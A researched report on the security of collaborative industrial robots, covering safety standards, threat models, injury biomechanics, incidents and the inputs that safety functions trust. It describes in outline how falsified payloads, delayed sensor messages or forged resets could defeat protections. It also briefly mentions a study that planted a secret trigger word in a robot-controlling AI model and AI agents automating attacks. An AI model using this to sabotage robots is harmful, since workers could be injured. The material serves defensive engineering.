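# Security of robots that work near people and expensive equipment

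## Robots that share space with people: basic terms and how safety differs from security

Industrial robots are programmable machines, most often jointed arms, that move tools or workpieces along several axes. Factories worldwide had about 5 million of them in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. For decades, factories usually protected workers by putting a fence around the arm. Many newer installations have no fence and instead use sensors and software to slow the robot, stop it, or limit how hard it can push when somebody comes near.

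Robot security deals with people who deliberately interfere with robots, for instance by steering them, switching off their protections or feeding them false information. It draws on the older disciplines of machine safety, which aims to prevent injury from faults and mistakes, and computer security, which aims to prevent loss caused by attackers. The two overlap when a robot works without a fence, because preventing injury then depends partly on software.

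### The parts of an installation

Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots*, analyse a spot-welding cell as a general example. A robot stands between a welding machine and a hand-over area, through which an operator sitting outside the cell exchanges workpieces. The robot carries the workpieces to the welding machine and back. The cell has open sides, so staff can walk in when they need to.

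The arm, or manipulator, is a chain of motorised joints. Engineers call the tool at its end the end-effector. In a cell like this one the tool is a gripper, but elsewhere it may be a screwdriver, a glue nozzle or a blade. The workpiece is whatever the tool holds or works on. A controller, often a cabinet beside the arm, runs the task program and calculates many times a second how far each joint should turn. People write and adjust that program with a teach pendant, a hand-held panel that usually has a screen, an emergency stop button and a switch that the user has to hold in its middle position for the arm to move.

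A safety controller works alongside the motion controller. It carries out the safety functions, which are control functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a monitored speed limit. Ideally it is independent, so that a programming error in the motion controller cannot disable it. The safety controller takes its limits, zones, payload and tool data from a stored safety configuration. Sensors feed both controllers. For example, a camera may give the motion controller the position of the next part, while a laser scanner near the floor signals to the safety controller that somebody has walked in. A network connects the cell to other machines, to production planning and sometimes to a supplier's remote maintenance service. Companies commonly link these networks to accounting and other business systems, and Gleirscher and colleagues point out that this greatly enlarges the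 range of possible threats.

Part 2 of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, groups these parts into nested units (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025). The robot consists of the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, including any communications interface. A robot system adds the tool and the equipment that supports it. A robot application adds the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. The application becomes a robot cell once it has safeguards that protect people, as Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content*. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and led the introduction of ISO's first specification on human-robot collaboration.

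### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer sells a robot that counts as partly completed machinery, because an arm without a tool or a task does not do anything yet. The integrator turns it into a working installation by choosing the tool, laying out the cell, connecting the sensors and setting the safety limits. The user is the company that runs the cell, and the operator is the person who works at it. Maintainers repair the machine, replace parts and update software. They may work for the user or an outside firm, and they often need more access than anyone else, sometimes with the normal safeguards open.

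Many companies buy the equipment and integrate it themselves, and may assume that the integration requirements do not apply to them. Nelson Shea stresses that the requirements apply to anyone who does the integration, whatever kind of firm it is. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of the standard and found that the list of tasks an integrator must consider in a risk assessment had grown from 10 to 22. The list now covers software integration, later changes to the application, reinstallation and disposal.

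This division of labour means that settings people's safety depends on pass through several companies, each with its own laptops, passwords and working practices. It can also leave nobody clearly in charge of repairs. In *Robot Hazards*, a paper from Alias Robotics, Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018) asked whether manufacturers who sell through distributors and integrators would train hundreds of them to install security patches by hand. Alias Robotics sells robot security, so it has an interest in the question, but the supply chain it describes is real.

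### Four degrees of sharing

People and robots can share a workplace to very different extents. Gleirscher and colleagues use a scale by Kaiser and colleagues with four degrees:

- encapsulation, where a fence encloses the robot's work area;
- co-existence, where there is no fence but the person and the robot keep to separate areas;
- cooperation, where they share an area but take turns in it;
- collaboration, where both work in the shared area at the same time, possibly very close together.

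Early accidents illustrate the case for fences. In 1979 a robot arm struck and killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker who had climbed a storage rack to count parts in a Ford casting plant in Michigan. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues report that the plant had no fence around the arm, no alarm to warn of its approach and no technology to change its behaviour when a person was present.

A steel fence protects people without having to detect them. Once the fence is removed, protection depends on knowing the person's position, the arm's speed, the weight it carries and the distance it needs to stop. Moving from encapsulation towards collaboration therefore makes protection depend on sensors, software and stored settings, all of which an attacker may be able to falsify.

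The degree of interaction within one cell can change from minute to minute. In the welding example, the robot has to stop if it and the operator are using the hand-over area at the same time. If the operator is only approaching while the robot brings a workpiece, the robot may keep moving with limited force. Gleirscher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most installations at the time went no further than having people and robots take turns, and that companies without enough practical guidance were resorting to barriers.

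Safeguarding terms also no longer refer only to fences. Nelson Shea notes that a robot cell may instead use scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. In the American version of the standard, ANSI, the US standards institute, describes a "safeguarded space" as one that sensors and scanners, as well as physical barriers, can create.

### Why only an application can be collaborative

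Robot arms for work near people are popularly called cobots, short for collaborative robots. ISO defined a collaborative robot as a type of machine in the 2011 edition of its standard, but has since dropped the term. In the introduction to Part 1 of the 2025 edition, which covers the robot itself, ISO (2025) states that only an application can be "developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application". The component maker IDEC quotes the definition of a collaborative application as one that contains at least one collaborative task, which is a part of the robot's sequence in which the application and the operator are within the same safeguarded space.

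The reasoning is simple if one puts a knife in the gripper. Suppose an arm pushes against a person with a force of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. Pressure is force divided by contact area:

pressure = force / area

The push produces a pressure of 20 newtons per square centimetre through a rounded surface of 5 square centimetres, and 10,000 newtons per square centimetre through a blade edge that touches 1 square millimetre of skin. The pressure is five hundred times higher with the blade, even though the arm, its motors and its force limit are the same.

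ISO's illustration compares a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. Gleirscher and colleagues also observe that the process, tool or load often poses a greater threat than the robot. They still use the word cobot for robots specifically designed for collaboration, but accept that a traditional robot with enough added sensing and control may do the same job. ISO also allows for this, since the safety functions behind a collaborative application can be in the robot, a separate protective device or both.

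The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes that determine their functional safety requirements, with a force test for Class I. A Class I arm can still be unsafe to work beside, depending on the tool attached.

Validation covers one combination of robot, tool, workpiece, program and layout. This matters for security because someone who rewrites the program or changes the stored tool data, possibly without going near the arm, creates a different application that nobody has validated.

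### Mobile robots and humanoids

A fixed arm can hit only what is within reach of the arm, its tool or its load. An integrator can measure that space and mark it on the floor. In ISO's vocabulary, a mobile robot is a mobile platform with an arm on it. Its danger zone moves with it, and it has to calculate its position from sensors and maps. In their study of hazards from such machines, Schlotzhauer, Kaiser and Brandstötter treat the drive system as a key element of overall safety.

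Humanoids must also keep their balance. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes normally hold the joints in place. A standing humanoid that loses power can fall over, so a stop that cuts power could possibly drop the robot onto the person it was meant to protect. ISO calls this property "actively controlled stability", meaning that the robot needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Four-legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots can have it too.

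Existing standards do not fully cover these machines. ISO 10218 does not cover hazards from mobility. A 2025 proposal for a new standard, which the British trade association MTA published as *ISO/NP 25785-1*, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots and that the one for service robots does not address industrial sites. The proposal, now a committee draft at ISO, excludes robots in homes and public places. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone walks around by remote control. ISO has a separate working draft for other industrial mobile robots.

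周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, for the Xinhua news agency, that China's industry ministry announced a week-long consultation in December 2026 on plans to write nine mandatory standards. One would cover the ethical design of humanoids, and the others include standards for mechanical and electrical safety. Humanoids may start working outside cages before these standards are finished. Koetsier (2026), a journalist, expects them to do so within 18 months, a forecast based partly on manufacturers' order books, in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*.

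### Safety and security

Safety engineers think of an accident as a combination of circumstances. Gleirscher and colleagues call the machine's part of the cause the hazard and the rest an environmental condition. For example, a robot arm moving toward the hand-over area is a hazard, and an operator reaching into the same area is the environmental condition that leads to a collision. Engineers try to prevent this combination, for instance by stopping the arm in time.

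Safety covers some deliberate acts as well as breakdowns. In 1981 Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki plant in Japan when a robot pinned him against another machine. Unhooking the wire fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it. Jumping the fence is misuse, and ISO's requirements cover misuse that a manufacturer or integrator can reasonably foresee. Urada was not trying to cause harm, whereas security deals with people who are trying to, or who at least want something the owner does not want them to have.

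Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues instead define safety as concerning damage the robot does to its surroundings, and security as concerning disturbance of the robot by its surroundings. This is easy to remember and shows how the two connect, since a disturbed robot may go on to hurt someone. But the definition is too loose. Intent is a better test, because dust on a sensor also disturbs a robot and is not a security problem.

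The two disciplines also calculate risk differently. Gleirscher and colleagues give the traditional safety formula as

safety risk = likelihood × severity

where likelihood is the chance that a hazard occurs and severity is how bad the result would be. For security they write

security risk = (threat × access) × (business impact, confidentiality, etc.)

The second line is more of a checklist than a calculation, because threat has no standard unit and the "etc." leaves the list of possible losses open. It replaces the chance of a fault with who might attack and what they can reach, and it adds stolen designs, halted production and a damaged reputation to injury as possible losses.

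The robot in the welding cell stores the weight of its gripper, and a wrong value could upset its estimate of the forces on its arm. The safety engineer asks how likely it is that an integrator enters the wrong number and nobody notices during testing. Careful commissioning makes that improbable, so the risk looks low. The security engineer asks who can change the number afterwards. If any computer on the plant network can, the risk looks high, however careful the commissioning was. Both answers are sound, but they address different questions, even though both engineers would call their answer "the risk" in a meeting.

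The word "integrity" also means different things in the two fields. Safety engineers use it for how dependably a function works despite faults, while security engineers use it to mean that nobody has altered the data without permission. A theft of welding programs can be a serious security incident without posing any safety risk. Security risk estimates can also go out of date faster than safety estimates. Failure rates of well-tested parts tend to change slowly, but the publication of one software flaw can give thousands of people a way to break into a system overnight.

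Gleirscher and colleagues describe the misuse of risk language as one of the biggest obstacles to joint work. One remedy they discuss keeps the safety and security analyses separate but sets points during a project when the teams must exchange specific information and settle trade-offs. That seems more realistic than a single shared risk score, which would have to put a broken wrist and a leaked drawing on the same scale.

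### Threat model, attack surface and trust boundary

Security engineers begin by writing a threat model, which states what needs protection, from whom, with what access, and against which actions. A short one for the welding cell might cover the protection of an operator's hands in the hand-over area from an adversary who has taken over a maintenance contractor's laptop. This adversary can reach the robot over the plant network but cannot enter the building, and could try to change the task program or the safety configuration. Engineers would need a separate threat model for an employee with a key to the control cabinet, because that employee has different access.

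The attack surface is the set of points where an adversary could enter data or commands, or physically interfere. Here it includes the network connection, the contractor's remote access, the teach pendant, any USB socket on the controller, and the sensors, since someone can block a scanner or place a misleading object in front of a camera. The adversary with the laptop can use only part of this surface.

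A trust boundary is where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, and where something should check them. One runs between the plant network and the robot's controller, and another should run between the motion controller and the safety controller. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues describe robots that have only an outer boundary. They say the external network typically has some encryption and authentication, but the internal network, which carries messages between controllers, motors and sensors, often lacks even a simple authentication check. Anyone who can plug into the internal network of such a robot has therefore bypassed its only trust boundary.

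## What a compromised robot can do to people, equipment and production

Someone who takes over a robot can cause four main kinds of loss:

- injury, when the arm, its tool or its load hits or traps a person;
- collision damage to the robot, nearby machines or workpieces;
- halted production;
- hidden defects in the products, which may injure somebody much later.

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, use a similar list but put injuries and damaged machinery in one category and add data theft. People and machinery need separate categories because safety functions exist to protect people and may not protect a machine tool. Data theft can also be expensive, but it can happen without the robot moving.

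### Why working close to a robot raises the stakes

The time a person has to get out of the way is the distance to the robot divided by its speed. Industrial robots in manual mode may move at up to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, an arm half a metre away takes two seconds to arrive, which is long enough to step back. Engineers in Montreal measured nearly 3,000 millimetres per second at the tool of a UR5, a small arm that Universal Robots sells for work near people. That tool would cover the same half metre in about 0.17 seconds, before most people had started to move.

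A fence makes this calculation unnecessary, because a compromised arm can reach only people who are already inside the fence. In an open cell, an attacker who has defeated the speed limit and the person detection faces no further barrier.

The tool can also be more dangerous than the arm, as with the knife in the gripper described earlier. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a study by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), collected forensic data on stab wounds. On average, a knife pierced bare skin at 76.5 newtons and three layers of typical clothing at 173.2 newtons. One option in an earlier edition of ISO 10218 allowed a robot to work near people if its static force stayed within 150 newtons, about twice the average force that pierced bare skin. An attacker could therefore cause a serious wound with a blade in the gripper without exceeding a limit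 of that size.

Universal Robots' list of hazards, which the security firm IOActive reproduces, includes sharp edges on tools and broken bones from a heavy payload striking a hard surface. The controller commands the tool as well as the arm, so an intruder might also open a gripper while it holds a heavy part above someone.

### Injury by impact and by trapping

Being hit by a robot is very different from being trapped by one. In a free impact the body can move away, whereas a trapped person has a wall, table or machine behind them. Haddadin and colleagues tested both cases with crash-test equipment and simulations, and published the fuller results in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009). For a free impact to the head they estimate the peak force as

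peak force = v × √(K × M_R × M_H / (M_R + M_H))

where v is the speed of impact, K the stiffness of the contact, M_H the mass of the head and M_R the effective mass of the robot in the direction of the blow. Once the robot is much heavier than the head, its mass almost drops out of the formula. An effective mass of about 17 kilograms already produces 90% of the maximum force. Being hit by an enormous robot at two metres per second is then much like running into a wall at that speed.

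Blunt impacts were less dangerous than the researchers had expected when the person was not pinned in place. DLR's lightweight arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head, without causing injury. The arm was programmed to keep moving after it detected a collision, as it might if an attacker had disabled its collision response. The result does not extend to heavy arms, which the researchers calculated, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, could break most bones of the face at 0.5 to 1 metre per second.

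Injuries are far worse when the person is trapped, and they then depend heavily on the robot's weight. The table gives simulated results for a trapped person hit at two metres per second.

| Robot | Force on the upper jaw | Force on the chest | Chest compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm | 1,200 N | 740 N | 14 mm |
| 54 kg industrial arm | 2,200 N | 850 N | 31 mm |
| 235 kg industrial arm | 5,100 N | 2,840 N | 66 mm |
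| 2,350 kg industrial arm | 23,600 N | 14,280 N | 228 mm |

In the simulations, all four arms hit with more than 660 newtons, which the researchers took as the breaking point of the upper jaw, and the heaviest could kill. The simulations assume that the robot brakes as hard as it can on contact, which a compromised robot might not do.

These results suggest that disabling collision detection would mostly make trapping more dangerous, while raising the speed limit would make both trapping and free impacts worse. Collision detection hardly softened a fast, hard blow, because the force peaked before the motors could absorb the energy. It made a large difference to slow trapping, especially when the arm was nearly straight, because a nearly straight arm can push outwards with very large force while barely moving. Without detection, the arm could break a trapped person's jaw from more than 27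 centimetres short of full extension. With detection, it could do so only in about the last 2 centimetres.

### The Montreal tests and the skull fracture claim

IOActive cites tests at the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) in Montreal as evidence that even the small UR5 can seriously harm a person. Citing a separate source, it adds that such arms have more than enough force at slow speeds to fracture a skull. The original account of the Montreal tests, *Should we fence the arms of Universal Robots?* (2014), published on the robotics site Robohub by ÉTS professor Ilian Bonev, does not mention fractures, though a reader of IOActive's text could easily take the skull claim for one of the test results.

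A student in Bonev's laboratory programmed the arm to push against a fixed metal force plate. When the target position was far behind the plate, the force peaked at just over 200 newtons and the robot made a protective stop, although at low speeds this took up to two seconds. The student then set the target only 50 millimetres behind the plate and made the arm move back and forth. At low speeds the robot never made a protective stop. At higher speeds the arm kept bouncing off the plate and striking it again, with peaks of nearly 1,500 newtons, until somebody pressed the emergency stop.

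Bonev attributed this to the controller, which did not measure force and seemed instead to compare the arm's actual and intended positions. When the target was just behind an obstacle, the difference never became large enough. In a separate series at 500 millimetres per second, with payloads of 1 to 5 kilograms, the highest force was again 1,500 newtons.

Those peaks came from metal hitting fixed metal, and Bonev warned that a standing person would not necessarily experience the same force. By the DLR figures, 1,500 newtons is more than twice the force needed to break the upper jaw, but less than the 2,000 to 3,000 newtons at which some studies found forehead fractures. A broken facial bone is plausible if the head is trapped against something hard. The tests do not show that a UR5 can fracture a skull, and they are more than a decade old, so they may not describe the current model.

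In a smaller test that has had too little attention, the team fitted a 5-kilogram tool and deliberately left it out of the stored payload setting. When they pressed the button that lets a person guide the arm by hand, the arm dropped at high speed. The same thing would happen if someone set the weight wrong by mistake or an intruder changed it.

### Damage to equipment, and why safety functions may not react

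In the welding cell described earlier, a changed position in the task program could drive the gripper into the welding machine. The collision may also damage the robot. In the DLR tests, impacts at one metre per second and above pushed the joints beyond their specified maximum torque for several milliseconds. Quarta and colleagues found second-hand robot arms with controllers for roughly $13,000 to $35,500, so the machine the robot hits may well be worth more than the robot.

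Safety functions may not prevent any of this. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot when a person approaches. If the cell is empty, the robot may run at full speed into the welding machine even though the scanner and every other safety function are working as designed. Force limits help only partly, because a push that would only bruise a person may still ruin a camera, a measuring probe or a delicate workpiece. The repeated blows measured in Montreal show that an arm can hit a solid object without a protective stop. They ended because someone pressed a button, and a plant that runs unattended at night would have nobody there to press it.

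An integrator can add boundaries around expensive machinery, or interlocks, which block one machine's movement while another is in the way. Attackers may target these safeguards too. agROBOfood's *Robot Security Study* records a 2021 workshop where robotics companies and researchers listed attacks they wanted to prevent, including disabling interlocks on production lines and thereby destroying machinery.

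Two attacks show that software can interfere with heavy equipment in this way, although neither involved a robot arm. In 2010 the Stuxnet virus physically damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing the speed of their motors, according to *Cybersecurity in the Age of Connected Industrial Robotics*, from the research institute SwRI. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the control system, but they did the damage with commands that the controller was able to give. In 2014 attackers used phishing (deceptive messages) to enter the network of a German steel plant. Quarta and colleagues report that the attack left the plant unable to shut down a blast furnace. This was dangerous in itself because a furnace needs a controlled shutdown, whereas a robot arm can usually stop safely within moments.

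### Halted production

Lost production is probably the easiest of the four losses to cause. Robots stop when they detect a problem, so an attacker may only have to block a scanner or trigger an emergency stop. An attacker can also stop production without touching a robot, by locking the computers that send orders to the factory. Companies also shut down their own plants to keep an intruder from reaching more systems.

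Quarta and colleagues quote a vice president of the robot maker FANUC as saying that unplanned downtime could cost up to $20,000 in potential profit per minute, and $2 million for a single incident. This was the usual estimate for years, but recent attacks on manufacturers have cost far more.

After a cyberattack in August 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion (about $2.55 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Most of the cost was lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). The total is more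 than a thousand times FANUC's figure for one incident, though it covers a whole economy and FANUC's covers a single company's profit. The attack apparently caused this loss without anyone taking over a robot. The Centre said the cost could be higher if the attack had significantly affected operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

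On 6 December 2026 the South Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution detected an attack and halted all 15 of its plants worldwide. Antoniuk (2026), in *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production*, reports that the company had shut down its own networks as a precaution and had so far found no sign that the intruders controlled any factory. Thirteen plants were running again two days later. Lee (2026), in *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories*, cites a securities firm's estimate that a three-day shutdown of all 15 plants would have disrupted up to $238 million in revenue. That is at most about $55,000 a minute across the company, and the actual loss should be smaller.

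### Defects that injure someone later

A robot can also do harm while appearing to work normally. An intruder could shift the welding positions in a car plant by a millimetre or two. The arm would stay within its speed, force and area limits, so its safety functions would not stop it. If inspectors missed the weakened welds, one could fail in a crash years later.

Quarta and colleagues say such small defects could be used to damage a competitor's reputation, and warn that defects in cars, other transport or military goods could kill. Robots make the problem larger because they repeat an error exactly. Jaguar Land Rover's UK plants normally build around 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), so a fault in every car would reach about 5,000 vehicles in five working days.

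Detecting sabotage would depend on quality control and on noticing that somebody had changed the robot's program. Program changes may be difficult to notice. Quarta and colleagues surveyed 20 robotics specialists and found that employees were often not accountable for changes to robot program code. A factory in that position might find bad welds but be unable to tell whether sabotage or an employee's mistake had caused them.

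### What has actually happened

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a malicious attack causing a robot to injure someone. Accounts of dangerous robots often mix three kinds of event that are worth distinguishing.

Robot accidents have injured and killed many people. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with a 1979 death at a Ford plant, on a day when its automated inventory system had a problem. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues list later deaths at a Volkswagen plant in Germany and a parts factory in India, both in 2015. In 2016 a robot crushed Regina Elsea, aged 20, at a car parts supplier in Alabama. Safety inspectors found 23 violations there, and the company had to pay $2.5 million.

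Totals for robot accidents are unreliable. The same paper cites at least 33 robot-related deaths and injuries in the US over 30 years, and more than 100 robot accidents a year in Germany. Differences in reporting probably explain most of that gap.

Robots outside factories have hurt people too. A 300-pound security robot knocked down a 16-month-old child in a Californian shopping centre in 2016, for reasons that were still unknown two years later. In 2026 a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a show, as Herda (2026) reports in *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy*. Another kicked the remote control out of a developer's hand at a demonstration in China, according to Heute's *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (2026). A software fault, an operator's mistake and an intrusion can look the same on video, so classifying any of these events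 as an attack would require evidence from the robot's records.

In demonstrations, people attack robots deliberately but arrange the tests so that nobody gets hurt. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, October 2026) reports a test in which a hacked robot stabbed a mock human hand. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a secret trigger word in an AI model that controls a robot. Such tests show that an attack is technically possible under the conditions the researchers chose, but they don't show whether any criminal would attempt one.

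The recorded crimes have mainly cost money. Lee reports that the security firm Intel 471 counted 1,379 cases of ransomware and data extortion against manufacturers between January and October 2026, or 16.8% of all the cases it tracked. Ransomware locks a victim's files or systems until the victim pays.

### Is injury by attack a realistic threat?

Sceptics can point to this record. Criminals mostly want money, and a stopped factory gives its owner an urgent reason to pay. Injuring a worker brings no obvious income and would prompt a much more determined police investigation. It also takes knowledge of the particular robot and cell, while ransomware works on ordinary office computers. More than half of the respondents in the survey by Quarta and colleagues did not consider cyberattacks on robots realistic. Their view is understandable, although the survey received only 20 replies to 50 invitations,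 too few to settle anything. Even *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a round-up of robot takeovers by researchers, judged the practical risk to most British households to be small.

Injury is more severe than the other losses because a company can restore its files and make up some lost production, but it cannot undo a crushed chest. Severity alone does not make an injury likely. There must also be somebody with a motive or a way for injury to happen unintentionally, and both exist. Participants in the agROBOfood workshop named revengeful employees and malicious consultants as possible attackers, who may already have access and know the cell. An extortionist might change settings only to cause disruption, without knowing that a maintainer is standing beside the arm. Quarta and colleagues also name states, which would not be limited by cost.

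The lack of confirmed injuries is good evidence that such attacks are rare today. It is weaker evidence that they will stay rare, partly because robots without fences are still spreading and attacks are becoming easier. Lee cites a report by the US Government Accountability Office that AI agents can now carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. The record may also be incomplete. In the survey by Quarta and colleagues, 76% of respondents had never had a professional security assessment, and a plant that does not look for intruders may record an attack as an accident.

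The sceptics are probably right that most of the money will be lost to ransomware, and a manufacturer planning backups or insurance should think about that first. But the design of the cell also has to account for injuries, because if a computer on the office network can change a robot's speed limit, an intrusion meant to extract a ransom could also put an operator in hospital.

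## How safety functions protect people, and which inputs they trust

A safety function compares information about the cell with stored limits, and slows or stops the robot when something is out of bounds. The information comes from sensors, messages from other devices, and values the integrator saved during installation. If any of it is false, the function can calculate correctly and still let the arm hit somebody. The function's performance level, a grade from a to e, describes how reliably it works despite faults, not whether its inputs are true.

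ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 specification on human-robot collaboration, described four ways for people and robots to share a workspace: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of that document. ISO now classes the monitored stop, renamed monitored standstill, as a general safety function.

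### Stopping and staying stopped

Most safety functions end in a stop. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a scanner detects a leg near the arm, while an emergency stop needs a person to press a button. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three types of stop. Category 0 cuts the motors' power at once and leaves the brakes to hold the joints. Category 1 brings the arm to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also brings the arm to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

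A protective stop needs a trigger, so if the signal from a scanner or light curtain doesn't change when someone approaches, the arm keeps moving. Integrators also use muting, which briefly suspends a protective device, for example to let a workpiece pass through a light curtain without stopping the line. The safety controller then relies on a second signal that indicates a workpiece is approaching. If that signal is false, a person can walk through the inactive curtain.

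The arm also has to stop in time. Its stopping distance varies with speed, posture and load, and Part 1 of the standard contains a mandatory method for measuring it. ISO lists functions that keep the stopping time or distance below a set limit. These functions depend on the stored payload value, because a heavy load takes longer to slow down than a light one under the same braking force.

An emergency stop works only if someone sees the danger and reaches the button, and the button's signal gets through. The protection it gives also depends on its span of control, which is the set of machines it stops. In the welding cell, a button that stopped the robot but left the welding machine running would give the operator only part of the protection they expected.

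Monitored standstill keeps the arm still with its motors powered, so work can resume quickly once the person has left. The safety controller watches the position sensors in the joints and cuts the power if a joint moves by more than a small tolerance. If the sensor readings freeze, the arm can move without the safety controller detecting it.

Ending the standstill needs at least as much care as holding it. The robot may restart when a sensor signals that the area is clear, or when somebody presses a reset button after looking inside. A false "clear" signal or a forged reset message would start the arm with a person still within reach, and the standstill function would not intervene because the release would appear valid.

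### Movement under a person's control

Programmers and maintainers often have to stand next to a moving arm. Their main protection is the enabling device, a switch on the teach pendant that they must hold for the arm to move. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard, because a frightened person may do either.

The signal from the enabling switch shows only that someone is holding it, not which movement that person expects. If an intruder has changed the program, a technician who presses a key to raise the arm may see it swing sideways, and the switch permits the swing until the technician notices and lets go. If that takes half a second, an arm moving at the usual manual limit of 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres before the switch even opens, and an arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres. The switch therefore also needs a working speed limit and, because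 that limit applies only in manual mode, a correct signal that the robot is in that mode.

Hand-guided control lets a person lead the arm by pushing it. A force sensor near the handle or torque sensors in the joints measure the load on the arm. The controller subtracts the known weight of the tool and workpiece, treats the remainder as the person's push, and moves the arm in that direction below a set speed.

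The subtraction explains why the arm in Montreal dropped when its 5-kilogram tool was missing from the stored payload. The tool's weight, about 49 newtons, gave the controller the same reading as a person pressing down with that force. A stored weight that is too high could make the arm rise by itself. Either movement can happen even when the force sensor is working perfectly.

### Speed and separation monitoring

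Speed and separation monitoring is meant to bring the robot to rest before a person can reach it. The method for calculating the distance is mandatory in the 2025 standard. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write it as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

where S is the protective separation distance and

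- S_h is how far the person moves towards the robot before it is at rest, or v_h × (T_r + T_s), with v_h the person's speed, T_r the system's reaction time and T_s the robot's stopping time;
- S_r is how far the robot moves towards the person before it starts to brake, or v_r × T_r, with v_r the robot's speed;
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking;
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it;
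- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position;
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

Zhang and colleagues worked out an example for a UR5 arm placing small blocks on a table shared with people. They assumed a human speed of 0.8 metres per second, a robot speed of 0.3 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds. They set C at 0.08 metres and each uncertainty at 0.02 metres. With constant deceleration, the braking distance is half the speed multiplied by the stopping time.

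Suppose the arm is really moving at 1.0 metre per second. It decelerated at 2 metres per second squared when it stopped from 0.3 metres per second in 0.15 seconds. At the same deceleration, it now needs 0.5 seconds to stop.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.3 m/s | Robot at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 0.184 m | 0.464 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, S_r | 0.024 m | 0.080 m |
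| Robot's movement while braking, S_s | 0.023 m | 0.250 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainties, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.120 m | 0.120 m |
| Total, S | about 0.35 m | about 0.91 m |

A monitor still set to 0.35 metres triggers too late to prevent a collision. During the reaction time, the person and the arm close about 0.14 metres of the gap. The arm then brakes as hard as it can, but hits the person about 0.12 seconds later, still moving at about 0.75 metres per second. This happens even though the sensor detects the person, the monitor triggers at the configured distance and the brakes work.

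The largest item in both columns is the person's movement. Zhang and colleagues assumed a speed of only 0.8 metres per second because the working space was small. The usual figure is 1.6 metres per second, which ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives for a walking person. If the person moves at that speed, the slow arm needs about 0.53 metres and the fast one about 1.38. A person who trips towards the robot could move even faster.

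Each additional 0.1 seconds of delay also adds 11 centimetres to the required distance in the slow example. The camera in these experiments located people's hands only ten times a second, so a position could be a tenth of a second old before the controller began its 0.08-second reaction. An attacker who can delay the sensor's messages might therefore cause a collision without altering any measurements, unless the safety controller rejects late messages.

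A robot arm that steers away from people still needs monitoring. The UR5 in the study moved as if virtual springs pushed it away from hands. In trials lasting over a minute, it spent an average of 4.6 seconds closer than 0.35 metres with the baseline setting, and 0.5 seconds with the strongest avoidance. The researchers wanted to show how tuning affects compliance, and a certified installation would need a separate function to stop the arm at the limit.

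#### Fixed zones and live calculation

Many installed cells do not recalculate the distance while running. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two production cells where a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed when both are empty, slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field, and comes to a monitored stop when the person enters the protective field. The field sizes are calculated in advance from the robot's speed, its braking and the delays in the scanner, control computer and brake. An acceptance test then confirms the fields, and they stay fixed during operation.

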